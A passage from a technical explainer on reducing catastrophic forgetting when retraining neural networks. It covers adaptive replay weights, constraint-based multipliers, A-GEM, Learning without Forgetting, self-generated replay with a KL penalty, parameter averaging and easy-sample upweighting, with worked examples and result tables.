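In their main tests, Atreya and colleagues compared the method with random replay only at a 20% share, so they did not show that it beats a well-tuned fixed weight. The runs they timed lasted about 100 steps of 4,096 tokens, too few to show a model most of the 31,729 old Wikipedia examples even once. If the main runs were about as long, the schedule would rarely have brought an example back for a second review.

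### Feedback from validation scores

An engineer who keeps some old data out of training can measure forgetting directly and raise w when forgetting grows. Ullah, Choi and Kim (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* for a network that outlines parts of the heart in ultrasound images. The network learned three datasets in turn, with up to 1,800 old images stored for replay. The program tracked the drop in validation scores on the earlier datasets, smoothed it to reduce noise, and strengthened replay as the drop grew.

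The third dataset labelled only the left ventricle, one of the three structures that the network had learned to outline. Treating the other two as background would have taught the network to ignore them, so the replayed images with full labels had to preserve its ability to outline them. The system had the highest final average accuracy of the continual-learning methods compared, and came close to a network trained on all the data at once. The comparison covers the whole system, including its rules for choosing and protecting stored images, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the controller alone.

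The replay method of Shen and colleagues also responds to feedback, but it uses success rates to choose which problems to replay, not to set their weights.

If a controller adds weight to the old-data loss in proportion to the measured forgetting, the extra weight lasts only as long as some forgetting remains. The network therefore settles at a point where it still does somewhat worse on the old data than it did before retraining.

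### Setting a limit on the old loss

Another approach is to decide how much loss on the old data is acceptable and let training find the weight. The problem then becomes

minimise L_new subject to L_old ≤ c

where c is the limit. Gu and colleagues used a criterion of this kind when they searched for the critical mixture ratio, allowing the old loss to rise by 0.05. The standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise L_new + λ(L_old − c), where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier. Subtracting λc doesn't affect the gradient, so for a given λ this is the mixed loss with w = λ/(1 + λ).

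The training program adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + s × (L_old − c))

where s is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the old loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the network can meet the limit without any help from old data, λ goes to zero. Unlike a proportional controller, this one keeps raising the weight until the network meets the limit.

The weight can be derived from the limit in the one-parameter model used earlier, where the old loss is ½h_oθ² and the new loss is ½(θ − 1)².

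| Curvature of the old loss, h_o | Weight w needed to keep the old loss at 0.5 or less | Weight w needed to keep it at 0.05 or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 19 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The weight needed to keep the old loss within a given limit varies considerably with the data. An engineer usually doesn't know the curvature but can often say how much forgetting is tolerable. With a curvature of h_o = 19 and a limit of c = 0.5, training on new data alone leaves the old loss at 9.5. A step size of s = 0.02 then raises λ from 0 to 0.18, and retraining with that value brings the old loss down to 0.49, just within the limit. In practice, the program updates λ during training. If s is too small, the network forgets a lot before λ is large enough, and if s is too large, λ swings back and forth.

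The program also needs an accurate measure of L_old. If it uses the loss on a small set of replayed examples, the network may memorise them, and λ will then fall to zero while the loss on the rest of the old data rises. Measuring L_old on held-out old examples avoids this, although the gradients still have to come from the training examples.

The method can fail when the trade-off curve has a dent. In the earlier example of three networks, B is the best choice under a limit of 0.7 on the old loss, but it does not minimize the weighted loss for any weight. In principle, the multiplier would stay near 1 while the best network switched between A, which is good on the old data, and C, which is good on the new.

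Some methods apply a limit at every step instead. Ullah and colleagues describe Gradient Episodic Memory, from 2017, which changes any update that would interfere with earlier tasks, and a cheaper successor, A-GEM, which uses a single average gradient for all the stored examples. When g_new·g_old is negative, A-GEM replaces the gradient of the new loss with

g_new − (g_new·g_old/‖g_old‖²) × g_old

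The factor in brackets, with its sign reversed, acts as a λ that the program recalculates at each step.

In the two-parameter linear model, the first step on the new point takes the parameters from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1). There, g_new is (0.8, 0.8) and g_old is (−0.1, 0), so λ is 8, or w ≈ 0.89. The corrected gradient is (0, 0.8), so the update changes only θ₂. If training continues this way, the model ends at (0.9, −0.9), where it fits the new point and predicts 0.9 on the old one, compared with 0.5 after training on new data alone. The error of 0.1 from the first step remains because the correction only keeps the old error from growing. Training on the mixed loss would eventually remove that error.

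### What the adjustments cost

An adaptive method is worth using only if it takes less work than finding a good fixed weight or gives a better result. The table lists what each method needs beyond ordinary replay. The two estimates assume that computing a loss takes a third as much work as a full training step on the same data.

| Method | Extra requirements | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
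| LARE | A running average of each dataset's loss | Almost none |
| Spaced repetition | A review record for every example | 3.5% more time than random replay, as measured by Atreya and colleagues |
| Replay on Demand | A reference model trained on the new data, and the original model's loss on every stored example | About one extra training run, plus roughly two thirds of a run for scoring |
| Feedback or a limit on the old loss | Held-out old data | About 10% of a run, if the program tests 1,000 old examples every 100 steps of 32 examples |

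By this estimate, Replay on Demand takes about as much compute as training with three different fixed shares, the number Thede and colleagues tested in each setting. Any advantage over a tuned fixed share would therefore have to come from better results, and the results were mixed. Tuning the fixed share could also take less compute than three full runs, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appear early in training.

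A smaller model can do much of the extra computation. Thede and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter reference model to train a 9-billion-parameter model and got similar results to those with a full-sized reference. They also recorded the sequence of batches that the method chose for the 4-billion-parameter model and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the same sequence. The loss on the old data rose by 0.024, compared with 0.483 without replay and 0.027 with a fixed 32% share. The loss on the new data was almost the same as with the fixed share. Trying different fixed shares on the small model would also save computation, though Thede and colleagues did not test whether the best share for a small model is also best for a larger one.

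## What to use when the old data is unavailable

Many people who retrain a network don't have the data it first learned from. Most developers of open language models publish the parameters but not the training text, and some datasets are private or too large to copy. The mixed loss still needs a term to replace L_old. A training example consists of an input and a target, the answer the network should give, and an engineer can replace either or both.

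In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, which uses the trained network's own outputs as training targets. Before retraining, a program feeds random inputs to the network and records its outputs, then mixes these input-output pairs with the new data. Training on the pairs helps preserve the network's earlier behaviour without using any old data. Random inputs work well for small networks, but random pixels look nothing like photographs, so later methods for image classifiers use more realistic inputs.

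### Recorded predictions on new images

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) uses the new images in place of the old data. Before training, the method runs the original network on every new image and records the probability it gives to each old category. It then adds outputs for the new categories and trains the network on L_new + λL_old, where L_old measures the mismatch between the network's current and recorded probabilities. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the network has to learn the species while still giving nearly the same probabilities to the old categories. Most of the experiments used λ = 1, or w = 0.5. The method takes little more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because both terms use the same images.

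The experiments started with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained on either more than a million photographs of objects (ImageNet) or 1.6 million photographs of places (Places365). The table shows the percentage accuracy on the old task after one new task was added.

| Old data | New data | Before retraining | New data alone | With recorded predictions | With real old data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
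| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 57.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Places365 | Bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet | Handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

The recorded predictions prevented about 60% of the forgetting in the first two rows. When the new data was handwritten digits, they prevented only 28%, while real old data prevented nearly all of it. Keeping the same predictions on digits only weakly constrains what the network does with photographs of objects.

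For the "new data alone" column, Li and Hoiem first trained the new output layer with the rest of the network frozen, as a precaution. Without that step, accuracy on ImageNet after learning the birds fell to 42.5% instead of 50.9%. The step mattered much less with recorded predictions, where accuracy without it fell only to 53.5%.

Li and Hoiem also tested a penalty on changes in the parameters. At the same performance on the new task, it preserved performance on the old task less well. They argued that many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the output. Training with the recorded predictions also usually improved accuracy on the new task. When they added indoor scenes to the Places365 network, accuracy on the new scenes was 75.2%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

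The method did worse when several tasks were added one after another. For each new task, the program recorded new predictions from the current network, including any errors the network had picked up since the start. After several additions, the network did worse on the oldest task than a network trained on the real data for all tasks.

### Text that the model writes itself

A language model can also generate the inputs, because it learned to produce text like its training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the original model, gave it only the start-of-text token, and sampled each following token from the probabilities the model assigned. They used no stored examples or written prompts.

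The first test of this method used a model with 2 million parameters that learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks. Ordinary training destroyed accuracy on the earlier tasks, while training with these examples preserved it completely.

Models tuned to answer questions are harder to sample from. Their developers usually train them only on the answers, so the models may not write realistic questions, and it is unclear which prompts would cover everything they know. Marek and colleagues gave only the opening marker to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model tuned this way. It still produced text resembling pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an account of the origins of Cinderella and Python code. Such samples probably contain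 few refusals or conversations, so an engineer who wants to protect those behaviours should also collect the original model's answers to suitable prompts.

### Ordinary loss and the KL penalty

One way to train on generated text is to treat it as ordinary text, with the loss −log p for each token. The other is to penalise the KL divergence between the original model's prediction and the current model's at every position.

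Suppose that, at some point in a text, the original model gives token k the probability q_k and the current model gives it p_k. If the next token is a random draw from the original model, the average ordinary loss is

−Σ q_k log p_k = Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k) − Σ q_k log q_k

The first term on the right is the KL divergence. The second depends only on the original model, which stays fixed, so its gradient is zero. The ordinary loss and the penalty therefore have the same expected gradient.

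The ordinary loss and the penalty differ in how much their gradients vary between draws. With the ordinary loss, the gradient for the score of token k is p_k − 1 if the sampled token is k and p_k if it isn't. With the penalty, it is always p_k − q_k, where p_k and q_k are the probabilities that the retrained and original models give token k. For example, suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and retraining has not yet changed them. The penalty's gradient is zero. The ordinary loss gives the first token's score a gradient of −0.3 in 70% of draws and +0.7 in the other 30%. These average to zero, but their standard deviation is 0.46, so the ordinary loss keeps changing the model at random even though it has forgotten nothing.

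A high weight on a small replay batch amplifies this noise. By default, Marek and colleagues used a replay batch a quarter the size of the new-data batch. With λ = 10, each replayed token counts 40 times as much as a new one, and the old-data weight is about 0.91, although only 20% of the tokens are replayed.

One experiment used λ = 10 to fine-tune a 205-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens of mathematics, after pretraining it on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the web text. It forgot least with the KL penalty, which worked about as well on self-generated text as on real pretraining text. Training with the ordinary loss on replayed text was only slightly worse. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

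### The Verilog experiment

The choice between the two losses mattered much more when the replayed text came from another source. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so the researchers used either text generated by the model or proxy data, a substitute that resembles the missing data. The proxy data was pretraining text from OLMo 3, an open model.

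With the KL penalty, both kinds of text almost completely prevented forgetting. Using the ordinary loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone.

Their explanation is that the ordinary loss forced Llama to learn another unfamiliar dataset on top of Verilog. The gradients support this. If token k follows a given context with frequency r_k in the proxy data, the average gradient of the ordinary loss is p_k − r_k, which starts at zero only if the original model already predicts the proxy data well. The penalty's gradient is p_k − q_k for any text, so it is zero until the model's predictions change.

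To see what this means for the weight, suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.7 after some phrase. The token follows that phrase 40% of the time in the proxy data and 10% of the time in the new data, and the phrase is equally common in both. The table shows the token probability that minimises the mixed loss.

| Old-data weight w | Ordinary loss on proxy data | KL penalty on proxy data |
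| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Raising w moves the model back towards its original prediction with the penalty, but towards the proxy data with the ordinary loss, where no weight can restore the original 0.7. If the phrase never occurs in the new data, fine-tuning on new data alone might leave the probability near 0.7, whereas the ordinary loss on proxy data, with enough training, pulls it to 0.4 at any positive weight. In that case, replay can do more damage than it prevents, and a higher weight makes the damage happen faster.

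An engineer who has only proxy data should therefore prefer the KL penalty, and can raise λ until the model starts to learn the new data too slowly. Anyone using the ordinary loss should include w = 0 in the trial runs, because training without replay may work better.

The penalty can block a correction, just as real old data that contains a mistake can. It also works only on the kinds of text it covers, which was probably the problem with InstructGPT's KL penalty. The Verilog result comes from only one small model learning one task.

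### When the loss on proxy data looks too good

Ordinary replay of proxy data sometimes works. When Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's pretraining data to Qwen3.5 models, it substantially reduced forgetting. The result may differ from that of the Verilog experiment because these Qwen models were base models, which had not been tuned to answer questions, so raw text was closer to what they already did.

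However, the models had forgotten more than their loss on the proxy data suggested. The table compares a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose replayed text was real old data. Both were trained on German with fixed replay shares. The fall in accuracy is in percentage points, averaged over four groups of tests.

| Replay share | Nemotron: rise in old loss | Nemotron: fall in accuracy | Qwen: rise in proxy loss | Qwen: fall in accuracy |
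| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.407 | 9.6 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| 17% | 0.122 | 6.7 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| 32% | 0.077 | 4.9 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| 65% | 0.051 | 2.9 | 0.007 | 2.9 |

For Qwen, a replay share of 17% removed 92% of the rise in loss on the proxy data but only about half of the fall in accuracy. By test scores, proxy data protected Qwen about as well as real old data protected Nemotron. But Qwen's accuracy fell more when its loss on the proxy data rose by 0.035 than Nemotron's did when its loss on its own data rose by 0.077. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a replay share of 65% held the rise in loss to 0.006, yet accuracy still fell by 6.7 points.

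The gap probably arises because Qwen partly learned the unfamiliar replay text, which hid some of its forgetting, as Thede and colleagues suggest. Before retraining, Qwen's loss on that text was indeed higher than Nemotron's (1.02 per token compared with 0.90), though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

They point out that a KL score would avoid the problem, because any change from the original model's predictions would raise it. They didn't test one, because it needs the original model's full predictions for every replayed token, whereas their method stores one number per sequence. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, full predictions for a million tokens take about 256 gigabytes. Running a frozen copy of the original model during training avoids this storage but requires more computation and memory.

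Whatever the replay loss, the final choice of w should depend on tests of the abilities that matter as well as on the proxy loss. Reasoning tests are especially important. With the replay shares that Replay on Demand chose, Qwen kept its factual knowledge about as well as with fixed shares, but its reasoning accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with about 10 without replay.

### Averaging with the original parameters

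An engineer can also do without a substitute for the old data by fine-tuning on the new data alone, then averaging the resulting parameters with the original ones. Thede and colleagues tried averages that put 20% to 80% of the weight on the retrained model. Training happens only once, so comparing several averages takes little compute.

Averaging did about as well as replay on one measure of forgetting, accuracy on the old tests, but much worse on the other, loss on the proxy text. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average with 80% weight on the retrained parameters had a loss of 1.809 on German, and its accuracy on the old tests fell by 5.1 points. With replay at 17%, the German loss was 1.796 and accuracy fell by 5.2 points. But the loss on the proxy text rose by 0.292 with averaging and only 0.035 with replay. Nemotron showed the same pattern on its own data, so the proxy data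 isn't the only cause. Averaging may harm abilities that multiple-choice tests don't measure, or the loss may exaggerate the harm.

### Weighting the new examples instead

An engineer can also leave out the old-data term and change how much each new example counts. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give more weight to the new examples that the original model already predicts well. Before training, their program computes the original model's loss ℓ on each example and sets its weight to

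e^(−ℓ/τ)

where τ is the median of these losses. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, one with half that loss gets 0.61 and one with twice that loss gets 0.14. The weights stay fixed throughout training. Examples that the model finds easy require little change to its parameters, so emphasising them should keep it closer to the original.

Two language models were fine-tuned on 395,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B. The first two tests, general knowledge and programming, measure what the model kept, and GSM8K measures what it learned.

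| Method | MMLU | Programming | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| Equal average of original and fine-tuned parameters | 53.3 | 34.6 | 57.0 |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 51.3 | 33.6 | 66.9 |
| Weighted examples | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |

The weights prevented most of the forgetting but lowered the GSM8K score by 1.4 points. Results for Gemma 2 2B were similar. Part of the improvement comes from a lower learning rate, which by itself reduces forgetting. Sanyal and colleagues chose the learning rate for each method by its GSM8K score, and the weighted runs ended up with half the rate of ordinary fine-tuning. The runs that penalized parameter changes used the same lower rate, so they are a fairer comparison. Weighting scored 0.6 points higher than the penalty on MMLU and 2.4 higher on programming, but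 1.3 lower on GSM8K, with one run of each method.

The weights reduced accuracy on the new task more for image classifiers. Averaged over six new datasets, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 91.8% on the new task with ordinary fine-tuning and 86.3% with the weights. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 36.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.1% with the weights. The effect on new-task accuracy varied widely between datasets. With the weights, accuracy on car models fell from 89.9% to 74.6%, but accuracy on dog breeds rose slightly.

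In a linear model, an example has a high loss under the original model if the old and new solutions disagree about it, so the rule gives little weight to the examples that would move the model from the old solution to the new one. In the simplest case that Sanyal and colleagues analyse, with τ set to the median loss, their formula implies that training moves towards the new solution at about a fifth of its speed in other directions. Training still reaches the new solution eventually, because every example keeps some weight, so the effect may fade over a long run, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's classifiers.

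The rule can also suppress what the model is meant to learn. When Sanyal and colleagues weighted individual tokens instead of whole examples, Gemma scored 23.7% on GSM8K, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. Most tokens had weights near 0 or 1, and the researchers suspect that those near 0 were the ones essential for learning the mathematics.

Corrected mistakes pose the same problem. If the median loss is 0.5 and the original model gives a one-token correction a probability of 1%, the correction's weight is about 0.0001, roughly 1/3,700 of the weight of an example with the median loss. Weighting by ease therefore suits new data that extends what a model can already do, such as more mathematics for a model that has already been trained on some. When the new data contradicts the model, a KL penalty on text that doesn't contain the mistakes is a better choice.
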